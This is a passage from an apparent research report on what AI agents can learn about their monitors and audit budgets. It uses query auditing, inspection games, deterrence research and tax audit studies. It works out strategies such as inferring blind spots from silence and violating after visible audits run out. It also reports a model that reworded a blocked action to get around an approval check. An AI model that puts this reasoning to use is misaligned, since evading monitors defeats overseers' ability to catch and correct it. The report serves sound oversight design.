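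People allow for innocent explanations when they interpret someone's silence. Young, Madsen and Yousefi (2023), in *The Epistemic Weight of Silence*, gave 325 British participants short dialogues about a politician who ignores a question on whether the government's tax reforms have worked. Participants took silence as a sign of bad news when the politician would have liked to give good news. They drew a stronger conclusion if the politician was the finance minister than if it was a junior member of parliament, who might simply not know. Similarly, if a monitor checks few actions, the lack of an edit may only mean that it didn't check the action. If silence is equally likely whatever the truth, it is no evidence at all. The paper illustrates this with Bertrand Russell's teapot, which supposedly orbits the Sun and is too small for anyone on Earth to see. The lack of sightings is no evidence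 against the teapot, because nobody would have seen it even if it were there.

How often a monitor checks matters most when an agent is trying to judge whether a kind of action falls in a blind spot. Suppose one possible monitor catches 90% of such actions when it checks, and another catches 20%. Real gaps can be wider. In *The Oversight Gap*, Xu (2026) measured an automated check that caught 99.7% of one kind of data leak and 1.4% of another.

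If the monitor checks every action, the good one lets 10% of these actions through and the weak one 80%, so a single silence is 8 times as likely with the weak monitor. If the monitor checks one action in ten at random, the good one intervenes on 9% of these actions and the weak one on 2%. Silence is then only 1.08 times as likely with the weak monitor (98% against 91%). The agent would need 32 silences in a row to reach a ratio of 10 to 1, and the good monitor would intervene at least once in 32 such actions with probability $1-0.91^{32}$, or about 95%.

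The good monitor, however, is 4.5 times as likely as the weak one to make an edit, whether both check every action or one in ten. The ratio stays the same because an edit proves that the monitor checked.

| What the monitor does | An edit favours the good monitor by | Silence favours the weak monitor by | Average leakage per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks every action | 4.5 to 1 | 8 to 1 | 0.40 bits |
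| Checks one action in ten | 4.5 to 1 | 1.08 to 1 | 0.02 bits |
| Records every action and never edits | (no edits) | 1 to 1 | 0 bits |

Checking one action in ten cuts the leakage to about a twentieth, but the good monitor then stops only 9% of these actions instead of 90%. The option in the last row avoids leakage entirely and still lets a reviewer find every action afterwards, but by then the harm may be done.

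The agent in these examples also knows how often the monitor checks, which a real agent may not. Suppose it considers a third possibility, that nobody checks anything, and initially thinks this as likely as each of the two monitors that check one action in ten. After 32 untouched actions, the probability of the good monitor is 3%, of the weak one 33%, and of no checks 64%, making no checks the leading explanation. But a system that records everything for later review would also leave every action untouched, so no number of untouched actions can distinguish it from no checks. An agent that took a long run of them as permission might be having everything it does recorded. It could judge better if it could also observe the audits themselves, since an overseer can carry out only a limited number of them.

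The agent may also see no edit because the monitor made one and the agent failed to notice it. If the tidying agent noticed 9% of edits without any false alarms, as Claude Opus 4.5 did with altered replies in Wang and colleagues' basic test, it would notice an edit after 5.4% of borderline actions under the strict monitor and 0.9% under the lax one. Noticing an edit would still favour the strict monitor by 6 to 1. But an action that looked untouched would lower the probability of "strict" only from 50% to 49%, and average leakage would fall from 0.21 bits to 0.013. In this example, the agent's ability to notice edits therefore matters about as much as anything the monitor decides.

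### A refusal that gives away the secret

Database researchers met a similar problem when they tried to protect people's records. A hospital might let researchers ask for totals and averages but not for any one patient's data. Someone could still work out a single record by combining several harmless answers, so the database needs an *auditor*, a program that refuses any query whose answer would complete such a deduction. Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim (2013) pointed out in *Denials leak information* that the refusals can also help with the deduction.

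Shmatikov's lecture slides, *Query Auditing*, present an example he credits to Nissim. A database holds three numbers, and the auditor must not let a user learn any of them. The user asks for their sum and gets 15. The user then asks for the largest, and the auditor refuses.

The user can work out why the auditor refused to give the largest number. Three numbers that add up to 15 have an average of 5, so the largest is at least 5. If it were more than 5, say 7, the auditor could safely have answered, because the answer would not show which of the three was the 7. If the largest is exactly 5, all three must be 5, and the answer would have disclosed everything. The auditor refuses only in that case, so the user learns from the refusal that all three numbers are 5, just as they would have from the answer.

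In another of Shmatikov's examples, a refusal combines with a later answer to reveal private values. The numbers lie between 0 and 100, and the auditor must not let anyone determine one to within about one unit. The user asks for the sum of the first two, and the auditor refuses. It refuses only when the sum is so low or so high that it would reveal both numbers, so they are either both between 0 and 1 or both between 99 and 100. The user then asks for the sum of the second and third and gets 50. This answer looks harmless on its own, but it rules out the high pair, because a number of 99 or more can't be part of a sum of 50. The first two numbers are therefore between 0 and 1, and the third is between 49 and 50.

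Kenthapadi writes in his doctoral thesis, *Models and Algorithms for Data Privacy*, that earlier work had overlooked this problem and that an attacker could use some of the auditors it proposed to expose a large fraction of the people in a database. An enforcement agency's choice of whom to investigate can also expose people. *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers* (Richter and Kusner, 2026) studies an organisation that watches which audits an auditor selects and uses them to identify the person who reported it.

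The analogy with monitors holds in one important respect, which is that a refusal, an audit and an edit all depend on something the observer can't see. An observer who knows how the decision is made can reason backwards from the outcome to what is hidden. Other knowledge sharpens the inference, as the sum of 15 did. In *Refusal in Incomplete Databases*, Biskup and Weibert assume a user who knows both the list of protected secrets and the refusal rule. They note that such a user notices a refusal immediately and can infer the reason for it. An agent that has read its monitor's published rules is in a similar position when the monitor blocks a command.

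However, the database user knows the rule and tries to infer the data, whereas the agent usually knows its own action and tries to infer the rule, which may be a language model's unwritten judgment. The database auditor also follows its rule exactly, so one refusal can be conclusive. A monitor's verdicts vary and the agent is unsure of its score, which is why an edit left the agent 86% confident rather than certain.

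An agent can be in exactly the same position as the database user. Suppose it knows that its monitor edits a deletion only when another department still uses the folder. The agent then learns nothing new about the monitor from an edit, but it does learn that another department uses the folder. This isn't leakage as defined here, though an overseer may have wanted to keep that fact confidential.

Database systems can also deliberately return false answers, which Biskup and Weibert list as the main alternative to refusals. An unannounced edit is more like a false answer than a refusal. The reasoning about refusals applies to an agent that can see the intervention.

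A database auditor can refuse some harmless queries, giving up a few statistics, so that its refusals no longer point to a secret. A monitor can likewise edit some harmless actions at random. But it can't make its interventions less informative by letting dangerous actions through, unless the overseer is willing to accept the damage.

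## What does a visible sequence of audits reveal about the audit budget?

An automatic monitor can score every action, but a person can carefully audit only a few. An agent that sees those audits can count them, and each one leaves the overseer with one fewer. Game theorists study the value of such a count in *inspection games*, which Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir trace to the arms control problems of the 1960s in *Inspection Games* (1995). Dresher gave an early example in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (1962), where an inspector may examine only a fixed number of events, such as earth tremors that might be secret nuclear tests. Von Stengel extended Dresher's game in *Recursive Inspection Games* (2016) to an inspectee who may break the rules more than once.

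### The rules and the value of the game

The game lasts $n$ periods, and the inspector can make up to $m$ inspections. In each period, the inspector decides whether to inspect, and the inspectee simultaneously decides whether to comply or violate. The inspectee sees each inspection after it happens, so it always knows how many are left. The inspector detects a violation if and only if it inspects in the same period.

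Suppose that the inspectee plans a single violation. If it gets away with it, it gains 1 and the inspector loses 1. If the inspector catches it, the inspectee pays a penalty of $b$, the inspector gains $b$, and the game ends. If the inspectee complies throughout, both get 0. The *penalty factor* $b$ therefore compares the cost of being caught with the gain from success, and $b=9$ means that being caught costs nine times as much as success would bring. One side's gain is always the other's loss, and the *value* of the game is what the inspector gets on average when both sides play as well as they can. Von Stengel proves that it is

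$$v(n,m)=-\frac{\binom{n-1}{m}}{s(n,m)},\qquad s(n,m)=\sum_{i=0}^{m}\binom{n}{i}\,b^{\,m-i}$$

where $\binom{n}{i}$ is the number of ways to choose $i$ periods out of $n$. While the inspector has at least one inspection left, but fewer than the number of periods, the best probability of using one now is $s(n-1,m-1)/s(n,m)$.

If the inspectee plans $k$ violations worth $g_1,\dots,g_k$, the numerator becomes $\sum_{i=1}^{k} g_i\binom{n-i}{m}$ and the denominator stays the same. The inspection probability depends only on the denominator, so the inspector can follow the same schedule without knowing how many violations the inspectee plans or has already got away with. This holds only if the penalty for each violation is proportional to its reward.

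### Two periods and one inspection

The smallest case has two periods, one inspection and $b=1$. The inspector's payoff depends on what both sides do in the first period:

| First period | Inspectee complies | Inspectee violates |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector visits | −1 | +1 |
| Inspector stays away | 0 | −1 |

The −1 at the top left arises because the inspectee has seen the inspector use the only inspection and can violate safely in the second period. If the inspector stays away and the inspectee complies, the inspection is still available for the second period, so the inspectee complies again.

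Let $p$ be the probability that the inspector visits in the first period. If the inspectee complies in that period, the inspector gets $-p$ on average. If it violates, the inspector gets $p-(1-p)=2p-1$. The inspectee does better by waiting when $p$ is high and by violating at once when $p$ is low, so the inspector does best where the two payoffs are equal, at $p=1/3$. The value of the game is then $-1/3$, which matches the formula.

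Von Stengel doesn't solve the version in which the inspectee can't see the visit. Suppose the inspector tosses a coin to choose the period. Whichever period the inspectee picks for its violation, the inspector catches it half the time, so its average gain is $\tfrac12\times 1-\tfrac12\times 1=0$. It could get the same by complying, so the value is 0. Seeing the visit therefore raises the inspectee's average gain by 1/3, or a third of what a successful violation is worth. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) has a formula for what the inspectee gains by acting on what it has seen, which also gives 1/3 for these payoffs.

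The inspectee gains that 1/3 by observing whether a visit occurs in the first period. This observation supplies 0.92 bits, since the visit had a probability of one third.

### Ten periods and two inspections

Suppose a reviewer has time to audit two of ten tasks carefully, and the penalty for being caught is nine times the gain from a successful violation. Then $s(10,2)=81+90+45=216$ and $\binom{9}{2}=36$, so the value is $-36/216=-1/6$.

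If the inspectee can't see the audits, the reviewer can make every pair of tasks equally likely to be audited, which gives each task a 20% chance of an audit. A violation then brings $0.8\times 1-0.2\times 9=-1$ on average, so the inspectee complies and the value is 0. Avenhaus and Krieger's general solution for unseen inspections confirms this. Inspections that never miss a violation deter the inspectee if they cover more than $1/(1+b)$ of the periods, which is 10% here.

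The reviewer would make a serious mistake by using the same even schedule when the inspectee can see the audits, because the inspectee would wait for the second audit and then violate with no risk of the penalty. It would succeed 80% of the time, failing only when an audit fell on the last task.

The best schedule against an inspectee that counts audits saves them for later tasks. It audits the first task with probability 1/12 and still has an audit left for the last task with probability 5/6. In the other 1/6 of cases, the audits run out before the last task, which produces the value of −1/6. An audit on the first task raises the inspectee's expected gain from 1/6 to 4/9, while the absence of one lowers it slightly, to 0.14.

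The price of being counted depends on the penalty. These are the inspectee's average gains with ten periods and two inspections, with the unseen column worked out in the same way as above:

| Penalty factor $b$ | Inspectee counts the inspections | Inspectee can't see them | Price of being counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 9 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.17 |
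| 49 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |

An inspectee that faces no penalty gains nothing by counting inspections, because it does as well by violating at once as by waiting. If the penalty is very large, a tiny chance of an early inspection is enough to deter it, so the inspector can save nearly all its inspections for the end. Counting is most valuable at an intermediate penalty, $b=4$, where the inspections would have been just enough to deter the inspectee if it couldn't see them.

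### When the agent doesn't know the budget

The inspectee in these games knows the budget from the start, but an agent may have to infer it from the audits it sees. Suppose the agent thinks the overseer will audit either two or five of its next ten tasks, chosen at random, and considers both budgets equally likely. If it sees three audits, it can rule out a budget of two.

A stretch without audits is harder to interpret. If nobody audits the first five tasks, all the audits must fall on the last five. This has a probability of 10/45 with a budget of two and 1/252 with a budget of five, so the smaller budget becomes 56 times as likely as the larger. But the overseer must now use the whole budget on half as many tasks, so the agent raises its estimate of the chance of an audit on the next task from 35% at the start to 41%, even though it is almost sure that the budget is small.

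The reverse happens if the overseer has no fixed number of audits and decides separately whether to audit each task, with a probability of either 20% or 50%. Five tasks without a visible audit then favour the lower rate by about 10 to 1, and the estimated chance of an audit on the next task falls from 35% to 23%. The agent learns about the rate, but the audits never run out. Von Stengel mentions an agreed frequency of inspections as a possible extension of his game. The drawback is an uneven workload. At 20% per task, the overseer would have to carry out four or more audits in about 12% of ten-task stretches.

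### Committing to a schedule

In arms control, catching a violation is a bad result for the inspector too, because the treaty has failed to prevent it. An overseer might feel the same about catching an agent attempting sabotage. When both sides lose from a caught violation, it matters whether the inspector can *commit*, which means announcing the inspection probabilities and being unable to depart from them. Von Stengel, building on work by Michael Maschler in the 1960s, imagines a roulette wheel that decides in each period whether to inspect, with odds that the inspectee can verify.

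Suppose that, in the same two-period game, a caught violation is half as bad for the inspector as an undetected one. Without commitment, the inspectee can't simply comply in the first period, because an inspector who expected that would save the inspection, and the inspectee would then do better by violating. Von Stengel's formulas give a 2/3 probability that the inspectee violates in the first period and an average loss of 2/3 for the inspector.

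With commitment, the inspector still visits first with probability 1/3, but uses the wheel to decide, so the inspectee can't keep the inspector away by behaving well. Complying and violating are now equally attractive to the inspectee, so the inspector can make it comply by raising the probability very slightly. The inspector's average loss falls to 1/3. Von Stengel proves that with commitment, for any number of periods and inspections, the inspectee complies as long as inspections remain.

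An inspector that commits to its strategy is still worse off when the inspectee can count its inspections. Once the inspections run out, the inspectee violates in every remaining period, up to the number of violations it planned, and on average it gains exactly as much as it would have without the commitment. In the ten-task example, a committed reviewer would see full compliance five times in six and a violation after the last audit one time in six.

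An AI overseer could use a program to choose audits at random, with no option for a busy reviewer to skip one. But the agent would have to know the policy and believe it, so this report later discusses when an overseer should announce what it does.

### Edits cost nothing, audits run out

A visit in the inspection game may catch a violation, and it also shows the inspectee that the inspector has one fewer inspection left. An overseer of AI agents usually splits these two functions between an automatic monitor and a person. Avenhaus and Krieger make a similar distinction in nuclear safeguards between site visits, which the operator can observe, and checks by instruments or remote surveillance, which it may be unable to observe.

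The automatic monitor can keep editing no matter how many edits it has already made. If the tidying agent saw two of its commands replaced in the morning, it would be wrong to conclude that the afternoon was safe. An edit may tell the agent something about the suspicion threshold, as the previous section explained, but the agent can't work out from the number of edits how many human audits remain.

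This changes if the overseer also sends every edited action to a human reviewer, because each edit the agent notices may then mean that one audit has been used. Claude Code has a weaker link between blocking and human review, since repeated refusals return the session to asking the user. Dresher's tremors fit this arrangement well, with the monitor as the seismograph and the reviewer examining a few of the events it detects. Von Stengel also suggests replacing the fixed number of periods with a random number of "suspicious events". However, his inspectee has no influence over when the inspector uses an inspection, whereas an agent's actions partly determine what the monitor flags.

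To count audits, the agent needs some sign that a person was involved. A comment in a reviewer's own words would be a clear sign. An approval that takes an hour, when the automatic check takes seconds, is weaker evidence, because the reviewer may have been away for most of that time and then approved the request without reading it. Many audits leave no sign, for instance when someone reads the record after the task has ended.

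Even an agent that recognises every audit of its own work may know little about the budget. If fifty agents share a reviewer who can do twenty audits a day, an agent that has seen two can't tell whether eighteen remain or none. It also may not know when the budget renews. In von Stengel's game, both sides know how many periods and inspections are left, and the inspectee's strategy of waiting for the last inspection depends on that knowledge. The strategy applies best to a single agent on a long task with a dedicated reviewer and a published limit on audits.

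### When being caught isn't the end

The game stops when the inspector catches a violation because, von Stengel argues, a known violator may face much tighter surveillance. An agent usually continues after an edit. If audits were the only check and being caught had no consequences for the agent, it could try again at every step until it reached one that nobody audited. It wouldn't need to count audits to succeed, so hiding them would not help the overseer. Von Stengel cites earlier games in which play continues after a caught violation, but these also assume that the inspector learns about the violations that inspections missed, which an overseer can't rely on.

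Most overseers probably fall between these extremes. They may edit the first suspicious action and take away the agent's access after several. The penalty factor then depends on what the agent would lose without access and how much it would care, and nobody knows how to measure that for a language model. The commitment result needs such a penalty, because without one even a perfectly credible schedule gives the agent no reason to comply.

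The assumption that an inspection never misses is easier to relax. Avenhaus and Krieger's solution for unseen inspections allows for misses, and if a successful violation is worth 1, inspections deter when

$$\text{share of periods inspected}\times\text{chance of catching a violation}\times(1+b)>1.$$

They illustrate this with a night watchman guarding a museum during a twelve-hour shift. A theft takes a quarter of an hour, so the shift has 48 periods, and a thief who is caught loses three times what he would have gained. If the watchman never misses a theft in progress, he needs 12 rounds, or one an hour on average.

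With $b=9$ and two audits in ten tasks, unseen audits still deter if they catch more than half of violations. Reviewers would catch far fewer if they were as inattentive as the paid testers in Anthropic's study, who refused a plainly dangerous command 13.6% of the time. At that rate, the overseer would have to audit at least eight tasks in ten. Making each audit more careful could therefore do more to deter violations than hiding it.

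The exact probabilities are less likely to carry over than the advice to keep some audits in reserve. Avenhaus and Krieger show, in a version with unseen inspections and false alarms, that the probabilities depend on which false alarms carry a penalty. If only false alarms before a violation do, the best schedule favours early inspections, but if later false alarms do too, it treats all periods alike. The games also assume an inspectee that calculates its best response and expects the inspector to do the same. People who have just been through an audit don't always reason that way, as the next section describes.

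## Do people and AI agents adapt to enforcement they can see?

People learn from enforcement, mostly in the direction Bayes' rule predicts. An arrest raises their estimate of the risk, and an offence the police miss lowers it. But the changes tend to be small or short-lived, and the estimates can be several times too high. OpenAI has published a clear example of an AI agent adapting to a check, which shows that agents can adapt but not how often or how accurately they do.

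Criminologists have surveyed the same people year after year about what crimes they have committed, whether the police caught them and how likely they think an arrest is. The comparison with the tidying agent is loose, because these people broke the law while the agent meant no harm, and a prison sentence has no obvious equivalent for a model. The surveys are still useful because they show how real learners respond to enforcement, whereas the earlier calculations assumed a perfect learner.

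### What an arrest teaches

Lochner (2003), in *Individual Perceptions of the Criminal Justice System*, studied the males in two American surveys. One began in 1997 with 9,022 children aged 12 to 16 and asked them each year how likely they thought they were to be arrested if they stole a car. The other had followed 1,725 young people since 1976 and in the 1980s asked similar questions about theft, break-ins and assault.

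Respondents' estimates were far above the real arrest rates. In the 1997 survey, the average answer for car theft was 61%, and even those who had stolen a car in the past year said 45%. The true rate was about 10%, according to official figures adjusted for unreported thefts. Some respondents may have thought the question was about someone who steals cars repeatedly, or pictured a random car instead of one that was easy to steal. So changes in a person's answers are probably more informative than the answers themselves.

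Lochner's model predicts those changes from two quantities. Let $E$ be the probability of arrest that a person expects, and $V$ the variance of their belief, which is larger the less sure they are. If they then commit an offence, Bayes' rule changes the expected probability as follows:

$$\text{after an arrest: } E+\frac{V}{E}\qquad\qquad\text{after no arrest: } E-\frac{V}{1-E}$$

Suppose a novice expects a 40% chance of arrest, give or take 20 percentage points, so that $V=0.2^2=0.04$. An arrest raises the estimate to 50%, and getting away with the offence lowers it to 33%. A veteran who also expects 40%, but give or take only 5 points, has already seen many outcomes, so one more moves the estimate only to 40.6% or 39.6%.

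Anwar and Loughran (2011), in *Testing a Bayesian Learning Theory of Deterrence Among Serious Juvenile Offenders*, fitted a model of this kind to a group with far more experience of arrest. They used data from Pathways to Desistance, a study of 1,354 young offenders in Philadelphia and Phoenix, nearly all of whom had committed a felony. Interviewers spoke to them every six months for three years and then once a year until the seventh (Loughran, Brame and colleagues, 2015, *Studying Deterrence Among High-Risk Adolescents*). For each period, Anwar and Loughran divided the person's arrests by the number of offences they admitted to, and treated this ratio as the new evidence.

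They found that an arrest after a single offence raised the perceived chance of being caught by 6.3%, compared with no arrest. If this is a relative increase, someone who would otherwise have put the chance at 40% would put it at 42.5%. If it means percentage points, they would put it at 46.3%. The change is modest either way, and Loughran and colleagues put it slightly lower, at about 5%. Because the evidence is the ratio of arrests to offences, one arrest after ten offences should count for much less than one arrest after a single offence.

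More experienced offenders responded less to an arrest, as the model predicts. If AI agents learn the same way, an agent that knows little about its monitor will learn most from the first few edits it notices, and one that has worked under the monitor for a long time will learn little from another edit.

### What people conclude when nothing happens

Most offences don't end in arrest, so offenders usually get away with them. In the older of Lochner's surveys, there were slightly fewer than five arrests for every hundred property crimes. He compared men's estimates of their chance of arrest in 1986 with those from 1983, allowing for any arrests in between. Men who had broken into a building or vehicle gave estimates 26 percentage points lower than otherwise similar men who had not. The difference was 19 points for assault, 12 for petty theft and 9 for larger thefts, though the last difference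 could have been due to chance.

An arrest for a property or violent crime raised the estimates by 7 to 18 points, but only the largest increase, for break-ins, was statistically significant. When Lochner counted offences and arrests rather than just noting whether there had been any, each break-in lowered the estimate by 4.3 points and each arrest raised it by 15.3. By those figures, a man arrested for his first break-in would raise his estimate of the risk by 11 points, while a man arrested once in ten break-ins would lower his by 28. The calculation is tentative, since only about 2% of the men reported a break-in.

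The results for teenagers in the 1997 survey were less clear. Those who sold drugs or stole usually lowered their estimates afterwards, by about 3 to 7 points depending on the method. The effect of an arrest for theft ranged from a rise of 8 points to a fall of 2, and was mostly indistinguishable from zero because the survey contained so few arrests. Lochner's data are therefore better evidence that people learn from getting away with a crime than that they learn from getting caught. Anwar and Loughran's study of serious offenders provides some of the missing evidence on arrests.

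Offenders' lower estimates of the risk of arrest could have other explanations. A teenager might have independently decided that the police were useless, and started stealing because of it. Or he might have become better at stealing, so his risk really fell. Lochner replies that neither story explains why people raise their estimates after an arrest. His point is fair but rests on the weaker half of his evidence. Matsueda, Kreager and Huizinga give it some independent support. They found that perceived risk also followed a Bayesian pattern among high-risk young people in Denver, who combined their earlier beliefs with new experience of crime and arrest.

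Learning of this kind can leave the most active offenders with the most misleading evidence. In Lochner's model, people offend only if they think the risk of arrest is low enough. Even if everyone starts with an accurate estimate, those who keep offending will tend to be those who have been lucky enough to escape arrest so far and have become overconfident as a result. The same could happen if many copies of an AI model worked under one monitor, and each attempted something harmful only when it judged from its own record that the monitor was lax. The copies that acted would disproportionately be those that happened to have seen few interventions.

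People seem to treat someone else's experience as evidence about their own risk only when that person is close or similar to them. Teenagers' estimates of their own risk changed with their brothers' offences, and Lochner could not show that they gave those offences less weight than their own. But in the older survey, being the victim of a crime had no clear effect, although victims usually find out that the offender got away. Neighbourhood disorder made no difference either. Two copies of the same model are more alike than any brothers, so one copy may treat another's experience as evidence about its own risk.

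### How long the lesson lasts

Lochner concluded that an arrest might affect someone's beliefs for a year or so and then have little influence. After he accounted for each person's usual level, less than 6% of a change in a teenager's estimate remained a year after it first appeared in the survey.

*Recency and decay effects in sanction risk updating* (*Criminology*, August 2026) examines the same question using the Pathways and Denver data. Each interview in these studies covers a period of months, so an arrest might have happened just before the interview or long before it. People with a recent arrest had raised their estimates by a relatively large amount. Among those arrested early in the period, the change was small and not statistically significant. When plotted against time since the arrest, the effect appears immediately and then declines.

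This could partly explain why Anwar and Loughran's average, which combines recent and old arrests, is so modest. However, the comparison is between different people at different times since an arrest, which isn't quite the same as tracking one person's belief over time.

An agent's record doesn't fade like this. If a refusal at step 12 is still in the record at step 90, the agent rereads the same words. If the software has cleared or summarised that part of the record, the refusal may be gone unless the agent wrote it down. Something like fading may still occur, because a model can give too little weight to a sentence in its record. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training could improve this. This finding doesn't settle whether they also lose track of refusals, but the two problems are probably related.

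### Does one arrest teach about every crime?

Someone looking for a blind spot needs to know more than the overall risk. A burglar who learns that the police are watching houses might give up crime or switch to stealing from cars.

Anwar and Loughran found that an arrest for an aggressive offence, such as assault, raised offenders' perceived risk of arrest for both aggressive crimes and crimes committed for money, though the rise may have been slightly larger for aggressive crimes. They concluded that learning is partly specific to the type of crime. Loughran and colleagues made a stronger claim in their 2015 summary, writing that an arrest appears to change perceptions only for the same type of crime. They warned that a crackdown on one type may lead offenders to switch to another. The original result supports a milder version of that warning.

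Lochner's data also suggest that what men learn from an arrest carries over in part to other crimes. Arrests for minor offenses such as vagrancy had little effect on how risky men thought the more serious crimes were. But men who thought one crime risky tended to think the others risky too, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.69.

This distinction affects what an agent does after an edit. If the tidying agent takes the edited deletion as a sign that its monitor is strict about everything, it will become more cautious in general and learn nothing about where the monitor is weak. If it decides that the monitor reacts to deletions in particular, it has started to learn what the monitor checks for. People seem to draw both conclusions to some extent.

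### From belief to behaviour

A higher estimate of the risk deters people only if they act on it. In Lochner's 1997 survey, teenagers who put the chance of arrest 10 percentage points higher were almost 5% less likely to steal a car afterwards. He also compared young men who had reported the same number of thefts, some of whom had been arrested. Those with an arrest committed 0.92 fewer thefts on average in the next period (standard error 0.52), just short of statistical significance. But the share who stole at all was slightly higher after an arrest. If the arrested men did steal less, they might have feared a harsher sentence the second time rather than a greater chance of arrest.

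The Pathways interviews suggest that the effect of raising someone's estimate of the chance of being caught depends on how high it already is. Among young offenders whose estimate was below 30%, differences in the estimate had no visible relation to how much they offended. Between 30% and 90%, offending declined steadily as the estimate rose, and above 90% it dropped much faster. An overseer might therefore see no change in the behavior of someone who had learned enough to raise their estimate from 10% to 16%.

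Uncertainty about the risk also seemed to deter people. For crimes committed for money, a higher perceived risk had a stronger deterrent effect on people whose estimates varied more, at least towards the lower end of the scale. Loughran and colleagues connect this with *ambiguity aversion*, a preference for gambles with known odds over gambles with unknown odds, and suggest that the police vary their patrols at random. A language model may not share this aversion. For a single decision, a model that simply calculated averages would treat an unknown risk averaging 20% the same as a known risk of 20%.

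Visible checks can also make people behave better without any arrests. Adams, McLean and Alpert (2026), in *Improving police behavior through artificial intelligence*, ran randomised trials in two large American police agencies, where an AI system reviewed officers' body-camera footage. The system could review much more footage than human supervisors had time for. In a department already under a court-supervised reform agreement, officers had fewer interactions that fell below professional standards. In the other, which had no outside oversight, officers had more highly professional interactions. These officers were mostly not trying to get away with anything, so they may be a better comparison for an ordinary agent than car thieves are.

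### Why a tax audit can raise or lower compliance

Tax researchers can decide who gets audited, so they can run experiments that criminologists can't. In a typical laboratory experiment, participants receive an income, decide how much of it to declare, and pay a fine if a random audit shows that they hid some. In many of these experiments, people declared less immediately after an audit. Researchers call this the *bomb-crater effect*, after soldiers who sheltered in fresh craters because they believed a second shell was unlikely to land in the same place.

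Whether the soldiers' reasoning is a mistake depends on how the audits are chosen. If every declaration has an independent 20% chance of an audit, anyone who thinks the chance has dropped after an audit commits the gambler's fallacy. But the inspectee in von Stengel's game is right to relax a little after each inspection, because fewer remain. Some participants may be applying a habit that makes sense in situations like that to a game where it doesn't.

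Another proposed explanation is *loss repair*, in which people who have just paid a fine hide more income to win the money back. *The Bomb-Crater Effect of Tax Audits* (Mittone, 2017) examined the gambler's fallacy more closely by accounting for how far participants reasoned in a Bayesian way. The results did not fit the idea that good Bayesian reasoners judge the chance of an audit correctly, and Mittone concluded that neither existing explanation was satisfactory.

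The effect may not be general. In *Does the Bomb-crater Effect Really Exist?*, Kasper and Alm tested both explanations in the laboratory, along with the possibility that people judge the risk by how easily they can recall an earlier audit. They found no evidence of a bomb-crater effect. An earlier version of their paper shows how an average can conceal opposite responses. In that version, they reported that audits had no strong effect overall, but that people found completely honest in an audit declared substantially less the next time.

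This pattern may arise partly because any change in people who have declared everything must be towards less honesty, while people who have declared nothing can only become more honest. Because of this limit, which researchers call *censoring*, the measured effect of an audit depends partly on how honest the group was beforehand. Censoring doesn't explain why honest people would change at all, however. They may have concluded that they had used up their share of audits, or that honesty had gained them nothing.

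*Tax compliance after an audit* (Kasper and Rablen, 2023) reports that studies of real taxpayers typically find higher compliance after an audit, while laboratory experiments frequently find the opposite. The paper's own experiment suggests that the result depends on how much there is to learn, how badly people misjudge the risk, and censoring. When audit selection did not depend on what participants declared, they thought another audit was less likely after being audited.

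People can learn much more from a real audit than from one in the usual laboratory game, where participants know the tax rate and the fine from the start. A real audit may reveal what the authority can detect, which kinds of income it asks about, or what the law requires. Tax authorities also tend to pick returns that look suspicious, so an audited taxpayer can infer that something about the return stood out. The delay may matter too, since a real taxpayer has a year to think about the next declaration, while a laboratory participant makes it within minutes.

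An agent could be in the position of either the laboratory subjects or the real taxpayers. If it knows that a program audits one task in five at random, an audit gives it no reason to change its estimate of the next one, as in the laboratory. If it doesn't know how its monitor selects actions, an intervention tells it something new, and its position is closer to a real taxpayer's. The usual effect among real taxpayers is reassuring for an overseer, because it suggests that people who learn more about enforcement often comply more. But a tax audit examines someone's affairs thoroughly, while a single edit to a command may suggest close attention in one place and nothing about the rest.

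Early experiences with audits may also matter more than later ones. *Social dynamics in tax compliance* (Morreale, Mittone and Casal) describes an "echo effect", in which people's first audit experiences lead to lasting habits of compliance or evasion. This resembles the finding that novice offenders learn more from an arrest than experienced ones do, although a habit can persist without any belief about risk.

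### An AI agent that changed its approach

OpenAI reported in July 2026 that a long-running model, when blocked at one step of a task, changed the form of its action and continued. The company concluded that such a model can learn an approval system's blind spots.

An agent that changes its approach after a refusal may be doing what it should. Claude Code's monitor explicitly instructs a blocked agent to look for a safer way, and an agent that ignored this would be less useful and no safer. The change is worrying when the agent still pursues what the monitor blocked and only makes it look different. For example, if the monitor blocks the deletion of a folder called "Invoices 2019 copy", the agent's overseer would want it to ask the user about the folder. An agent that instead finds a less noticeable way to get rid of the folder has adapted to the monitor rather than to what its overseer wants.

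OpenAI's case is of the second kind, and the evidence is unusually direct because the model wrote, both in its comments to the user and in its reasoning, that it was trying to get round the check. It had therefore noticed the intervention, attributed it to a check and used that inference, which meets most of the conditions for leakage to matter. It did this in pursuit of the task it had been given. The case also shows that a model can respond to a monitor without long experience of it.

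One case cannot show how common this behaviour is or where the model's knowledge came from. A model trained on large amounts of writing about software may already know how automatic checks tend to work. If so, it might have learned from the block only that a check was present, and the leakage could have been small. Success at one step also doesn't show that the model knows the monitor's blind spots in general. Finally, the intervention was an open refusal, and the same model might not have noticed an unannounced edit, or might have drawn no conclusion from it.

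OpenAI writes that its previous models would stop and return to the user when they ran into the limits of their environment, while this one often kept trying. The older models may have understood the limits equally well but not persisted. If so, how long a model keeps trying could determine how much it learns from enforcement, because each further attempt brings another response from the monitor.

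OpenAI paused access to the model, trained it further and added a monitor that looks at the whole sequence of actions. It then replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. The replays could not reproduce every original action, partly because the model's actions vary by chance, so the before-and-after comparison is inexact. The replays also did not measure how much the model had learned about the old safeguards.

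Larger collections of agent records could show how often agents adapt, but they would be easy to misread. In the Pathways study, young offenders whom courts sent to institutions went on to average 1.2 new arrests a year, while those put on probation averaged 0.63. The gap nearly disappeared when researchers compared offenders with similar histories, so the harsher sentence did not appear to explain it. An overseer might likewise find that agents with many edits go on to propose more suspicious actions than agents with few. Those agents could have learned something from the edits, or the monitor could have edited them often because their tasks involved riskier commands all along.

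### Inferring a rule and knowing a monitor

To learn a monitor's threshold, an agent has to infer an unstated rule from the responses to its actions. Researchers can test this ability without a monitor, for example by giving a model a puzzle or simple game with no instructions. The model makes a move, sees what changes, and tries to work out the rules.

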